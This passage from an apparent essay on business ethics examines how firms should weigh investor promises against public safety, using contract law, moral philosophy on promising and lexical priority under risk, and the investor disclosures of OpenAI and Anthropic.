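In the United States, many courts follow § 178 of the American Law Institute's Restatement (Second) of Contracts (1981). Under § 178, a court first checks whether legislation makes the term unenforceable. If not, the court refuses enforcement only if the public policy against enforcing the term clearly outweighs the interest in enforcing it, so a close case goes to the party seeking enforcement. The interest in enforcement includes the parties' justified expectations, any forfeiture that a refusal would cause, and any special public interest in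 enforcing that term. The weight of the policy depends on how strongly statutes and earlier decisions support it, how likely a refusal is to further it, how serious and deliberate any misconduct was, and how directly the misconduct is connected to the term.

Under this test, the case for enforcing the agreement to sell heaters without a cut-off would be weak, because the misconduct is deliberate, the term itself requires it, and the investors' expectations are hardly justified. The case for enforcing the June target would be much stronger, since the term is innocent on its face and the investors have paid in good faith. A court may also refuse to enforce one term and uphold the rest of the agreement if the term was not an essential part of the exchange and the party seeking enforcement did not engage in serious misconduct.

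The UK Supreme Court adopted a comparable approach in *Patel v Mirza* (2016). Patel had given Mirza £620,000 to bet on a bank's share price using inside information. Mirza never received the information or placed the bets, but he kept the money. All nine justices held that Patel could recover it, although the agreement was to commit a crime. Lord Toulson, for the majority, said that a court should consider whether refusing the claim would serve the purpose of the prohibition that the claimant broke, whether refusal would affect any other public policy, and whether it would be proportionate. Proportionality depends on factors such as how serious the conduct was, how central it was to the contract, whether it was intentional, and whether one party was much more to blame.

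Lord Sumption agreed that Patel should recover his money, but objected that this approach would replace a legal principle with judicial discretion. A firm that wants to know before June whether its target binds it would have reason to share his concern, because weighing factors gives it less certainty than applying a fixed rule would. But the result under the older English test could depend on whether a claimant had to mention the illegality to prove the claim, which has little to do with how serious the wrong was.

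*Patel* also shows that a party who escapes an illegal bargain may still have to return what it received. American law is less generous to the claimant. Under the Restatement, a claimant generally cannot get repayment under an agreement that is unenforceable on grounds of public policy, unless the loss would be disproportionate or the claimant was excusably ignorant or withdrew in time.

### What investors can authorise

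Investors' claims rest on managers' fiduciary duties as well as on contracts. The business ethicist Kenneth Goodpaster, in *Business Ethics and Stakeholder Analysis* (1991), applied an old property maxim, that nobody can give what they do not have, to these duties. Investors have no right to endanger their neighbours for profit, so they cannot pass that right to managers. A manager's duty to shareholders therefore never extends to dangerous acts, and she cannot defend such an act by saying that she owed it to them.

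Goodpaster's argument resembles Grotius's argument about promises, and it works best for the general duty to seek returns. It counters the idea that managers are morally exempt because they act for others. But it does not establish which risks investors could rightly impose if they ran the business themselves. The owner of a small factory may rightly expose her neighbours to some danger through ordinary work. To apply the argument to a one-in-a-million risk of death, one must already know whether an owner could justify that risk.

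In *Fiduciary Duties and the Shareholder-Management Relation* (1994), John Boatright questioned the relation on which the argument depends, asking what is so special about shareholders. He found the usual answers weak. He argued that owning shares does not by itself explain why managers should put shareholders' interests above other people's, and he did not think that managers are really shareholders' agents or have made them a promise. He thought the best case for the duty was one of public policy, that society gains when managers run corporations for the benefit of shareholders.

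If Boatright is right that the duty is justified by its benefit to the public, it would be odd to cite it as a reason to endanger the public. But a rule can serve the public in general and still do harm in a particular case. Owens makes a similar observation about armies, which could not function if an order lost its force whenever a soldier reasonably believed that it breached some other obligation. A soldier told to commandeer a private car may therefore have a duty to obey despite his doubts. An order to kill large numbers of innocent civilians is different, because no reasonable soldier could treat its justification as someone else's concern. Companies may likewise need managers who do not reopen every moral question before carrying out a plan, but that does not justify ignoring a serious danger to life.

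### The launch date

The financing agreement in the launch case mentions the launch but not the danger, and launching a product is ordinarily innocent. If both sides had seen the accident estimate when they signed, the promise resembles the one to sell heaters without a cut-off. If the estimate came later, the promise resembles the June target, and the investors have a much better claim that the promise binds.

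A priority rule is needed whether or not a promise to act wrongly binds. A promise can be void for this reason only if the promised act is wrong, and whether the early launch is wrong depends on whether the risk is adequately justified. The investors lose $500 million if the firm waits, even if the promise is void, so someone still has to compare that loss with a one-in-a-million chance of death for each of 10 million people. If the loss justifies the risk, launching early is not wrong and the promise binds as usual. If it does not, the promise adds no reason to launch. Treating wrongful promises as void is therefore a modest priority rule, under which a promise cannot help to justify endangering anyone.

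If a promise to act wrongly counts as a reason to keep it, making the promise can change which option has the stronger support. In *Promising to Do Wrong*, Lin imagines a dean who can fund one teaching post. The History department needs it more, but Classics would hire her cousin. Lin gives the reasons for funding History a strength of 10 and those for funding Classics a strength of 8. If a promise adds 5 to the side that keeps it and takes 5 from the side that breaks it, promising the post to Classics raises its score to 13 and lowers History's to 5. If the promise is worth only 0.5 each way, the reasons for funding History remain stronger, at 9.5 to 8.5. A firm could similarly sign a contract for an early launch date so that launching early would seem obligatory.

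To rule this out, Lin proposes that a promise increases a reason's power to require an act, but not its power to justify an act that would otherwise be wrong. The launch date could then oblige the firm to launch if launching was already permissible, but could not make it permissible. Owens would resist a complete ban, since he thinks a serious enough promise might justify shoving someone aside on the way to a bus stop. The risk to each outsider from the launch may seem no worse than a shove, but over the whole population it amounts to 10 expected deaths, and it is hard to see how a launch date could justify those if $500 million did not.

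Suppose, then, that the firm ought to wait. Owens holds that a promise excludes only some reasons for breaking it, and that if the remaining reasons are enough by themselves to justify a breach, the promise no longer binds and nobody is wronged. A promise to launch on a given date clearly excludes the firm's convenience and a better offer from another customer as reasons for delay. It is less clear whether it excludes the discovery of a 1 in 1,000 chance of an accident that would kill 10,000 people. In the launch case, the agreement has no clause excusing a delay for safety, which investors could take as evidence that the firm promised to launch on that date whatever happened. If it did, the firm wrongs them by waiting, even though waiting is justified, and should ask for their forgiveness. If the parties never thought about such a danger, the firm may owe investors only an explanation and,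 as Riedener and Schwind would add, a launch as soon as it is safe.

In court the investors might do better. No statute forbids the launch, so under § 178 they could argue that no public policy clearly outweighs their interest in the launch date. The firm would answer that refusing to enforce the promise would directly protect the public. Even if the investors won, a court would be unlikely to order a dangerous launch, because the usual remedy for breach of contract is money. The firm could then wait the six months and pay damages, and the amount might depend on how the parties had divided this risk when they signed.

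## Conflicts a firm foresaw when it took the money

Suppose the firm in the launch case already suspected the danger when it signed the financing agreement and promised a date. Many people would say that it brought the conflict between its investors and the public on itself, and they would have little sympathy for it. The implications are less obvious for the investors, who may have known as much as the firm did or nothing at all.

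### Traps of one's own making

Thomas Aquinas called a person "perplexed" if he seems bound to do wrong whatever he does. Aquinas denied that anyone can be in this position through no fault of his own, but accepted that someone can be perplexed in a qualified sense because of an earlier wrong he has not put right. In one example from the *Summa Theologiae*, a man who seeks empty praise sins if he does his duty for the sake of praise, and also sins if he neglects it. He is not really trapped, because he can give up the bad motive.

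In *The Theory of Morality* (1977), Alan Donagan defended moral systems against the charge that they are inconsistent if their rules can require one person to do two incompatible things. He argued that a system is defective only if this can happen to someone who has obeyed all its rules. A man who promises the same car to two buyers has already broken a rule by making a promise he could not keep, and his predicament results from that breach. Philosophers now call this a self-imposed dilemma.

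Donagan's reply may successfully defend the rules, but it does not settle who should get the car or weaken either buyer's claim. Aquinas's example is more useful in practice because it suggests looking for a way to undo the earlier wrong. The firm could tell its investors what it knew and ask them to release it from the date, or pay them for an extension. It would have to choose between its investors and the public only if the investors refused.

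Ruth Barcan Marcus disagreed with Aquinas and Donagan about whether blameless people can face real moral dilemmas. *Moral Dilemmas and Consistency* (1980) describes a card game with two rules, that black cards beat red ones and that high cards beat low ones. The rules clash when a red ace meets a black two, but they are consistent because a whole game can pass without such a pair turning up. Marcus thought moral rules could be consistent in the same way and still leave innocent people in dilemmas where guilt is appropriate whatever they do. She concluded that people ought to arrange their lives and institutions so that such conflicts seldom arise.

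A firm has to apply this principle before it signs. Suppose it thinks there is a 1 in 5 chance that safety will require the six-month delay. A clause allowing the delay would then cost the investors $100 million on average, or $1,000 each, and the firm could offer them better terms in exchange. If the delay became necessary, it would still cost $500 million, but the firm would not be breaking a promise.

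The principle cannot require people to avoid every conflict, since they could do so only by making no commitments. A firm that took reasonable precautions and still ended up in a conflict has not failed by Marcus's standard.

### Promising while unsure

When a firm raises money, it may not know whether its product will be safe by the date its investors want. Liberman's *Permissible Promise-Making Under Uncertainty* sets four conditions for making a promise. The promised act and the intended means must be permissible, the promise must not deceive, the promisor must be properly committed to keeping it, and she must have a realistic view of what she can do.

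Uncertainty about outside events is compatible with all four conditions. A teacher may promise to mark 10 papers in a day even though bad news might distract her, but she may not promise to mark 100. Liberman thinks uncertainty about one's own will is a more serious problem. If you promise to come to a friend's party but expect to drop out if a more exciting one comes along, you have not promised in good faith.

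By these standards, the firm may promise a launch date if it has good grounds to expect the product to pass its safety tests in time, but not if it plans to skip the tests or is relying on luck. Liberman also thinks a realistic assessment matters more when the stakes are higher, as they are when a mistake could kill 10,000 people.

It is harder to judge a firm that intends to keep the date it promised investors unless it discovers a lethal fault. Its commitment is conditional, like that of the guest who will come unless a better party turns up. Unlike a better party, though, a danger to strangers' lives is a good reason not to keep a promise. The firm may still deceive investors who believe the date is unconditional, but it could prevent this by stating the condition in the agreement.

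### What foresight changes

When someone who takes on an obligation could foresee a conflict, that foresight can have three separate effects, which concern different people's claims. People often talk as though its only effect is to make the obligation count for less.

Investors who were told about a possible conflict before they invested can claim less if it occurs. Similarly, someone who buys a house cheaply because it stands beside a noisy road cannot demand compensation for the noise. How much less the investors can claim depends on what they knew and whether they were free to refuse, not on how well the firm behaved.

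A firm that knowingly binds itself weakens its plea that it has no choice. If it tells the public that it must launch because of a contract, it has to admit that it signed the contract knowing the danger. The plea fails because the firm foresaw the conflict and could have avoided it, not merely because it took on the obligation voluntarily, which is true of every promise. The firm's foresight does not reduce the investors' claim. If it did, the man with one car could reduce his buyers' rights by being reckless.

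Fault increases what a firm owes the investors it disappoints, but they may have a claim even when the firm is not at fault. During a storm in 1905, the crew of a steamship in Duluth kept it tied to a dock, and waves threw the ship against the dock, causing $500 of damage. In *Vincent v. Lake Erie Transportation Co.* (1910), the Minnesota Supreme Court accepted that the crew had acted prudently but still made the shipowner pay. Similarly, a firm that rightly waits may owe its investors something.

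The comparison is imperfect because the shipowner damaged the dock to save his own ship, whereas the firm waits to protect outsiders. Although the outsiders benefit, asking them to pay would mean charging them to avoid a danger that the firm itself proposes to create. A blameless firm could more reasonably ask its investors to share a loss that nobody foresaw. A firm that saw the danger and kept quiet cannot fairly ask that, and it owes its investors an apology for the original promise as well as for the delay.

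### Informed and misled investors

Suppose again that the firm put the chance of a safety delay at 1 in 5 when it signed. Informed investors saw this estimate and obtained terms worth an extra $1,000 each to cover the risk. The delay then becomes necessary, and each investor loses $5,000. Even with the extra $1,000, each is $4,000 worse off, but they accepted that possibility at a fair price. If the firm now paid them $5,000 each, they would have received the extra $1,000 for a risk they did not end up carrying.

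The firm may still be seriously at fault, because it promised a date that it knew might endanger people and did not reserve the right to delay. But the people it wronged were the outsiders, and investors who knowingly joined the bargain can hardly demand a larger payment because it was reckless.

Now suppose the firm hid the estimate. The misled investors received no allowance for the delay and had no chance to refuse the risk. They can ask for $5,000 each, which would put them where an on-time launch would have. Or they can ask to be put where they would have been had the firm told the truth. That means only $1,000 each if they would have invested anyway on better terms, or their whole investment back if they would have stayed away. English courts generally use the second measure for deceit, while many American courts will award the first, the value of the bargain. Deception therefore does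 not always increase the sum, but it does prevent the firm from arguing that the investors accepted the risk, and it is a wrong in its own right.

Whether investors had notice of a danger is therefore a separate question from whether the firm was at fault. A firm may be badly at fault and still owe informed investors very little. If nobody could have foreseen the danger, the firm is blameless, but its investors may be entitled to the full $5,000 under the contract because they had no notice either.

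Being misled still gives the investors no stronger claim to the launch itself. Their complaint is against the firm, and the people the launch would put at risk took no part in the deception. If cheating investors strengthened their claim to an early launch, a firm could make endangering the public more acceptable by lying to its investors.

Compensation also depends on who the investors are. The firm can pay lenders from its profits. If the investors own all the firm's shares, any money it pays them comes out of a company they already own, so they would be better off only if someone else paid, such as the directors who hid the estimate or those directors' insurers. For shareholders, addressing much of the moral residue may require something other than money, such as a full account of what happened and the removal of the people responsible.

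### When a party to a contract causes its own difficulty

In English law, the doctrine of frustration ends a contract when a later event that is neither side's fault makes performance impossible, illegal or radically different from what the parties agreed. A party cannot rely on frustration that it brought about itself.

In *Maritime National Fish v Ocean Trawlers* (1935), a Canadian company had hired a trawler that could fish only with a type of net that required a licence. The company operated five such boats and applied for a licence for each, but the minister allowed only three and let the company choose the boats. It left out the hired trawler and then argued that the hire contract was frustrated. The Privy Council, then the final court of appeal for Canada, rejected the argument because the trawler lacked a licence through the company's own choice.

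The Court of Appeal in London was stricter in *The Super Servant Two* (1990). A Dutch company, Wijsmuller, had agreed to carry a drilling rig on one of two special vessels. It planned to use *Super Servant Two* and had committed *Super Servant One* to other customers. When *Super Servant Two* sank, Wijsmuller could not serve everybody. The court held that the contract was not frustrated, even if the sinking was nobody's fault, because Wijsmuller had chosen which customers to serve with the remaining vessel. This seems harsh, since any choice would have left some customer without a vessel. But a clause in the contract allowed cancellation after accidents at sea, and the court let Wijsmuller rely on it unless its own negligence had caused the sinking.

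A firm that postpones a lawful launch for safety would probably fail to establish frustration, because it can still launch and has chosen not to. It might succeed if a regulator banned the product. If the regulator instead allowed the firm to launch one of two products and it chose the one other investors had financed, its position would be much like the trawler company's.

Courts can treat a difficulty as self-induced even when the firm was not morally at fault. Wijsmuller did nothing wrong by taking on several customers, and a firm that waits may be doing what it ought to do. Both can still be liable, because the courts are deciding which party to the contract should bear a loss. The cases also show the value of Marcus's advice, since a suitable clause can protect a firm where the general law would not.

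### What OpenAI and Anthropic told their investors

An investor may have notice that a product could be dangerous but not that the firm would give up returns to avoid the danger. If the firm delays the product, the second kind of notice matters more to her claim, because without it she could say that she knew the product might be hazardous but expected the firm to sell it anyway.

OpenAI once gave its investors clear notice of the second kind. Before its restructuring in October 2025, it ran its business through a company controlled by a nonprofit. The operating agreement stated that this company's duty to the mission of developing safe artificial general intelligence for everyone's benefit would "take precedence over any obligation to generate a profit". OpenAI also warned that the company might never make a profit, and advised investors to view their money "in the spirit of a donation".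 An investor who accepted those terms could hardly complain that a delay for safety broke a promise to put returns first. She could still complain about a delay caused by mismanagement, because it would not serve the mission.

The warning reduced what investors could claim, but they could still put pressure on the firm. When the nonprofit's board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, in November 2023, investors and most of the staff pushed for him to be reinstated, and he returned within a week.

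On 26 October, Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, filed its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the document an American company files before first selling shares to the public. Anthropic states on the cover that, as a public benefit corporation, it must balance stockholders' financial interests, the interests of people its conduct materially affects, and its purpose of developing and maintaining advanced AI responsibly "for the long-term benefit of humanity". This duty does not rank the three, but Anthropic had also warned in its offering documents that its board might not resolve conflicts among them in shareholders' favour, according to CNA's *What is a public benefit corporation, the Anthropic legal structure?*. Anthropic's investors were therefore warned that they might lose such a conflict, while OpenAI's were warned that they would.

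Anthropic was more explicit about the danger. It warned in its S-1 filing that the technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*), and that increasingly autonomous systems might take harmful actions at scale without human intervention. A week later, it amended the filing to say that it might "imminently" meet its own definition of dramatically faster progress due to AI (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*).

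Long lists of risks are common in such filings, as the finance professor Jay Ritter points out in CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*, and they may give investors little notice of any particular risk. But a warning about human extinction is unusual. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, argues that the company still played down both the danger and its willingness to make real sacrifices for safety. He also reads the filing as showing that Anthropic would not slow AI development on its own. If he is right, Anthropic warned investors more clearly about a catastrophe than about a delay that would cost them money.

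Anthropic priced its initial public offering at $83 a share on 18 November 2026, and trading began the next day, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026). It was the largest initial offering on record, raising $81.3 billion, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO* reports that on the first day of trading the chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to pace training and deployment, "taking as long as is necessary" to be confident of safety. If Anthropic later delays a model, investors who bought after hearing him have a much weaker complaint than those who bought at the offer price, who had committed their money before he spoke.

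Anthropic has also bound itself to its suppliers, though published totals differ widely:

| Source | Amount | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| Outlook Business | $417 billion | Minimum future payments |
| Los Angeles Times | Roughly $500 billion | Deals Anthropic cannot cancel |
| 24 Chasa, relaying Reuters | At least $518 billion | Ten years of computing infrastructure |
| Rijo, from the amended filing | $895.4 billion | Purchase commitments and leases, including those signed after September |

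Reuters reported that about 80% of the $518 billion is either non-cancelable or payable whether or not Anthropic uses the capacity. That is about $414 billion, so the two lower totals may largely cover the same obligations. The highest figure is the most recent, and Anthropic attributes substantially all of it to computing and infrastructure.

Of that total, $69.8 billion falls due within 12 months, according to The Tech Portal, and Anthropic held $131.8 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of September. It could make those payments even without the proceeds of the offering, so it would be hard to argue that the payments forced it to release a dangerous model in the coming year. The argument may become stronger later, because the full $895.4 billion is about 13 years of revenue at the third-quarter rate. According to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday*, Anthropic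 warns in the filing that many infrastructure costs are fixed while revenue depends largely on customers' use, so slow growth could strain its finances and raise the risk of default.

A long safety delay is one way growth could slow. Anthropic made these commitments while describing the danger, so it could not later present the financial pressure as a surprise. It might defend the contracts by saying it needs the computing power for its mission, including its safety research, and that may be a good reason for them.

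Some of the suppliers are also investors. Alphabet, Broadcom, Microsoft and Nvidia were among the companies that bought $26 billion of shares privately alongside the offering. If Anthropic puts safety first, its warnings reduce what these companies can claim as shareholders, but not what it owes them for computing capacity.

### People who agreed to nothing

A firm cannot treat its investors' acceptance of a risk as permission to impose that risk on anyone else. Investors who dislike the risks in a prospectus can decline to invest, but people who live close enough to be harmed by an accident have no such choice, even if they can read the same prospectus online.

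Notice to investors can still help outsiders by weakening the investors' claim. If the investors in the launch case accepted $1,000 each to cover a possible delay, they cannot easily insist that avoiding the delay justifies endangering 10 million people. Under a rule that compares claims, their $500 million loss therefore counts for less than the same loss to misled investors, but under a rule that adds up losses, both count in full, because investors are just as much poorer whether or not anyone warned them.

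Warnings may also leave outsiders worse off. A company that discloses a risk is less exposed to a shareholder lawsuit if the risk materialises, so it has one less financial reason for caution. There might also be too little money to compensate the victims of an accident. Nolan quotes Anthropic's warning that the insurance industry as a whole may lack the capacity to cover a catastrophic AI incident. However, outsiders could use such a warning as evidence that the company foresaw the danger, even though the company wrote it to protect itself against its investors.

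## Lexical priority and the problem of small risks

A rule gives safety lexical priority over returns if it puts the public's safety ahead of investors' money however much money is at stake. Such a rule gives the strongest protection to members of the public, who agreed to nothing. The term comes from John Rawls and refers to the order of words in a dictionary, where the second letters of two words matter only if the first letters match. A lexical rule is easy to apply when a firm knows what will happen, but much harder when it knows only the odds.

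### Danger first, returns second

To apply a lexical rule, a firm describes each option with an ordered pair of numbers. The first measures public safety and the second investors' returns, and higher is better for both. Option (a₁, a₂) ranks above option (b₁, b₂) if a₁ is greater than b₁, or if a₁ equals b₁ and a₂ is greater than b₂. Suppose one option is certain to kill one person and costs the investors nothing, which makes it (−1, 0). Another kills nobody and costs them $500 million, which makes it (0, −500). The second ranks higher because 0 is greater than −1, and it would still rank higher if the loss were $500 billion.

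Much of the rule's appeal comes from cases in which a firm would knowingly kill someone for profit. Suppose a firm knows that running a machine will kill one of its neighbours and earn its investors $11 million. If a life is worth $10 million and nothing else matters, the firm should run the machine. Most people would find that appalling, and would not change their minds if the profit doubled.

Martin Smith (2025), in *How to Model Lexical Priority*, discusses the standard example, a choice between killing an innocent person and giving a mild headache to any number of people. Judith Jarvis Thomson thought it obvious that the life comes first, though Alastair Norcross has argued against this. It is harder to say whether a life also takes priority over investors' losses, because losing $5,000 is worse than having a headache, and a few of the 100,000 investors in the launch case might have to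 go without heating or medicine.

### When the death is only possible

*Absolutist Moral Theories and Uncertainty* (Frank Jackson and Michael Smith, 2006) illustrates the problem of risk with a skier who is about to cause an avalanche that will kill ten people. The only way to save them is to shoot him. Suppose shooting him would be permissible if he were causing the avalanche on purpose, but killing an innocent person is always wrong, even to save ten. Nobody knows for certain whether he is acting on purpose. Anyone who accepts the absolute rule must therefore decide how likely his innocence has to be before the rule forbids shooting him.

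In *Lexical Priority and the Problem of Risk*, Huemer (2010) extended the argument to all theories with lexical priorities and examined three possible answers. One is that a rule with lexical priority forbids any act with the slightest chance of violating it. This is absurdly demanding, as an unqualified right against being put at risk would be. For example, if breaking a promise were always wrong, this answer would forbid you from doing anything, since you may have promised not to do it and then forgotten.

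Another answer is that the rule forbids only acts that are certain to violate it. But hardly any acts are, so the rule would almost never apply.

The remaining answer is a probability cut-off. Suppose the rule forbids shooting anyone who has more than a 5% chance of being innocent. Two skiers are threatening separate groups of ten people, and each has an independent 4% chance of being innocent. Under the rule, you may shoot either skier, whether or not you shoot the other. But the chance that at least one of them is innocent is nearly 8%, so you may not shoot both.

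Huemer thinks this violates a plausible principle, which he calls Two Rights Don't Make a Wrong. According to this principle, if each of two acts is appropriate whether or not you do the other, then it is appropriate to do both. The words "whether or not" exclude cases in which one act changes the effects of the other, as when a bomb disposal officer could defuse a bomb by cutting either of two wires but would set it off by cutting both.

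Many absolutists would permit shooting the skier even if he were innocent, so Huemer relies more on the example of criminal trials. Suppose it is always wrong to knowingly punish an innocent person. Courts that convict only when guilt is highly probable will still almost certainly punish some innocent people over millions of trials.

Huemer argues that limiting the absolute rule to intended deaths does not avoid the problem. A firm can be fairly sure of its own intentions, but someone who intentionally harms a person may not know whether that person is innocent. The limited rule would also do little to protect the public from companies, which seldom aim at anyone's death.

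### The launch case under each answer

Suppose the firm in the launch case could also abandon the product, at a cost to its investors of $5 billion.

| | Chance of the accident | Expected deaths | Loss to investors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Launch now | 1 in 1,000 | 10 | None |
| Wait six months, then launch | 1 in 100,000 | 0.1 | $500 million |
| Never launch | None | None | $5 billion |

If every risk counts, waiting ranks above launching now, as most people would expect. But never launching ranks above both, even if it would cost $5 trillion. Similarly, if one more safety check would cut the risk from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 100,001, preventing about a millionth of a death on average, the firm would have to buy it at any price. The investors' money would matter only in choosing between options with exactly the same risk, which a firm seldom has.

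If the rule counts only deaths that are certain to occur, it forbids none of the three options. It would even allow a launch with a 99% chance of an accident if the returns were large enough.

Now suppose the firm may ignore any accident with a chance below 1 in 10,000. It must not launch immediately, because the chance is 1 in 1,000, but after six months the chance falls below the cut-off. The delayed launch then counts as no more dangerous than abandoning the product, and it saves the investors $4.5 billion, so the firm should wait and then launch. Most people would probably want this verdict.

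But suppose the firm has twenty such products, each with an independent 1 in 100,000 chance of an accident after the delay. If the firm considers each launch separately, it is permitted to launch them all. The chance of at least one accident is 1 − 0.99999²⁰, or about 1 in 5,000, which is twice the cut-off, so the firm is not permitted to go ahead if it treats the twenty launches as a single plan.

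A cut-off on probability also doesn't depend on how many people would die. The firm could ignore a 1 in 20,000 chance of killing all 10 million outsiders, which amounts to 500 expected deaths, but not a 1 in 5,000 chance of killing one of them. A cut-off on expected deaths would avoid this, though risks below it would still add up over many launches.

### Separate scores for safety and satisfaction

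Critics often model lexical priority by giving a death infinite weight. This creates an extra problem, because any chance of an infinite loss is infinitely bad. Smith imagines a doctor with three cures for a fatal disease. The first has a 20% chance of killing the patient, the second a 1% chance and the third a tiny chance. The doctor should obviously use the third, but infinite weights make all three equally bad. They would also make launching now and waiting six months equally bad.

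Lee-Stronach (2017), in *Moral priorities under risk*, argues that lexical priorities can give acceptable guidance without infinite weights. The version in his doctoral thesis, *Morality Under Risk* (2018), describes a public official deciding whether to raise the speed limit for self-driving cars. Passengers would enjoy the extra speed, but more pedestrians might die, and she believes that no amount of passenger satisfaction could justify a pedestrian's death. She calculates separate expected scores for safety and satisfaction under each limit, and considers satisfaction only if the safety scores tie. Suppose there is a 5% chance that pedestrians will be careless, whatever the limit. If carelessness scores −1,000 for safety under the higher limit and −2 under the lower one, the expected safety scores are −50 and −0.1, so she should keep the lower limit.

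Even with separate scores, a small risk can decide the choice. In another version of the example, the higher limit makes pedestrians so alert that the chance of carelessness is only 1 in 1,000, compared with 45% under the lower limit. The safety scores are −1 for the higher limit and −0.9 for the lower, so the lower limit still wins and the passengers' satisfaction has no effect. Lee-Stronach therefore adds a cut-off so that the official ignores any possibility that is too improbable compared with the most likely alternative. If the cut-off is odds of 1 to 99, she ignores carelessness under the higher limit. The higher limit's safety score then rises to 0, and she should raise the limit.

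Those odds are only an illustration, and they would be far too lax for the launch case, since they would let the firm ignore the accident and launch at once. For the rule to imply that the firm should wait and then launch, the cut-off would have to be something like 1 to 9,999, or a probability of 1 in 10,000.

Lee-Stronach thinks the right cut-off varies from one decision to another. The right one would do most for safety if the official always followed it, and satisfaction matters only for choosing between cut-offs that are equally safe. An official who took every dubious conspiracy theory seriously would make worse decisions about safety, so she should ignore some possibilities. Which ones she should ignore depends on the stakes, the quality of her information, her ability to weigh evidence and the time she has.

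This is a good reason not to spend time on far-fetched possibilities, but it does little to help investors. The firm in the launch case has already estimated the risk. Ignoring the remaining 1 in 100,000 chance would allow a launch that carries 0.1 expected deaths, without freeing the firm's engineers to work on a worse hazard. By Lee-Stronach's test, the firm should apparently take the risk into account, and so never launch. He concedes that people better able to handle tiny probabilities might face the original problem again.

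### A ceiling on the lesser good

Lee-Stronach's thesis also contains an approach that needs no cut-off. Each additional cured headache adds less value than the one before, and the total approaches a ceiling without reaching it. If the ceiling is 10 and saving a life is also worth 10, no number of cured headaches is worth as much as saving a life. But a 1% chance of saving a life is worth only 0.1, so curing enough headaches for certain can be worth more.

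Suppose that in the launch case each death scores −10 and that investors' losses, however large, can never reach −10 in total. Suppose also that those losses score −4 if the firm delays the launch and −8 if it never launches. Launching now scores −100 for its 10 expected deaths. Waiting scores −5, which is −4 for the investors' losses and −1 for its 0.1 expected deaths. Never launching scores −8. So the firm should wait and then launch, as before. The rule avoids two of Huemer's problems because it is neither irrelevant nor impossible to follow.

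However, the third problem returns. Together, twenty delayed launches carry 2 expected deaths, which alone score −20, while the investors' losses from abandoning all twenty products would always count for less than 10. The firm may therefore go ahead with each launch considered on its own, but should abandon all twenty when they are considered together. Lee-Stronach finds a similar conflict among charitable gifts. If each gift counts separately, giving money to a headache charity in instalments is worth more than giving it all at once. If all gifts count together, curing a headache today is worth less because of headaches that somebody cured long ago.

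The ceiling also makes one investor's loss matter less because other investors have lost money too. Smith objects to bounded values of this kind because they value people's wellbeing unequally. The conflict may be hard to avoid. Barrington (2022), in *Deontological decision theory*, argues that, given some modest assumptions, the view that some quantity of one good is better than any quantity of another is incompatible with the view that people unaffected by a choice are irrelevant to it.

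### Ten million pills

Smith keeps the separate scores and the idea of a de minimis risk, one so small that a decision rule may ignore it. But he thinks probability is the wrong test for deciding which risks are de minimis.

He imagines a pile of 10 million identical-looking pills. Ten are lethal, the rest cure headaches, and your friend has a headache. Suppose you may ignore any outcome with a chance below 1 in 5 million. The chance of picking a lethal pill is 1 in a million, which is above that threshold, so you may not give your friend a pill. But the chance of picking any particular lethal pill is only 1 in 10 million, so if you treat the ten as separate outcomes, you may ignore them all. Each harmless pill is just as unlikely to be picked, so if you list all 10 million outcomes separately, you ignore every possible outcome and have nothing left to calculate with.

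A firm could exclude a danger from consideration in the same way. Suppose its engineers trace the 1 in 1,000 chance of the accident to twenty equally likely causes. Each has a chance of 1 in 20,000, which is below the cut-off of 1 in 10,000. If the firm considered the causes one at a time, it could ignore them all and launch at once. Lee-Stronach's cut-off never excludes every outcome, because it compares each outcome with the most likely one. But Smith shows that listing the outcomes in finer detail can still change which ones it excludes.

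Smith adds a second measure, normic risk, which depends on how abnormal an outcome would be, and therefore how much explanation it would need. If you drive to the pharmacy in a well-maintained car, sober and wide awake, and somebody dies in a crash, something unusual must have happened, such as brake failure. If you pick a pill at random and it is lethal, that needs no special explanation. You may therefore ignore the risk of a fatal crash if the crash would be abnormal enough, but you may not ignore the risk of poisoning, even if only one pill in a billion is lethal.

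To use the framework, you first set aside outcomes more abnormal than a chosen level. You then rescale the probabilities of the remaining outcomes to add up to 1 and work out an expected score for deaths for each option. Lesser goods count only if those scores tie.

In the launch case, the result depends on what the firm does with the six months. Suppose the danger comes from a part that is defective in one batch in 1,000, and the firm does not know whether its own batch is defective. An accident would need no more explanation than a lethal pill. Merely switching to a supplier with one defective batch in 100,000 would not change this, so the firm would still not be permitted to launch. But suppose the firm spends the six months testing its batch and fitting an automatic shut-off. An accident would then require both a wrong test result and a failed shut-off. That would need much more explanation,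 so the firm might be entitled to ignore the risk.

Normic risks also do not add up as probabilities do. We can explain why at least one of two accidents happened by explaining whichever is easier to explain. So if the firm may ignore each of twenty accidents, it may also ignore the possibility that at least one of them happens. This removes Huemer's conflict between single launches and the set. But by the same reasoning, a million launches, each with a 1 in 100,000 chance of an accident, would count as safe, although they would cause about ten accidents and 100,000 deaths. Smith admits that his framework can classify a highly probable outcome as negligible, which he finds troubling. He suggests a stricter threshold when the stakes are high, and points out that people may take a negligible risk into account if they wish.

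### Cheap safeguards and extreme dangers

Smith, in *In Defence of Normic De Minimis Expected Utility Theory*, answers three objections from Björn Lundgren and Orri Stefánsson to a version of the framework without lexical priorities. The first applies to any rule that ignores small risks. If the firm ignores the accident, it has no reason to fit even a free safety device that would prevent it. Smith suggests breaking ties between options by comparing them again with the ignored risks included. This gives the firm a reason to fit a free device, but it doesn't apply if the device costs a dollar, because the options are then no longer tied.

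Lundgren and Stefánsson also object that people could ignore dangers that are easy to manage, such as an early case of Lyme disease. Smith replies that a traveller with no symptoms and no known tick bite may reasonably ignore that possibility when booking a trip. But the traveller is risking her own health and holiday, while a firm that saves a dollar on a safety device is risking other people's lives.

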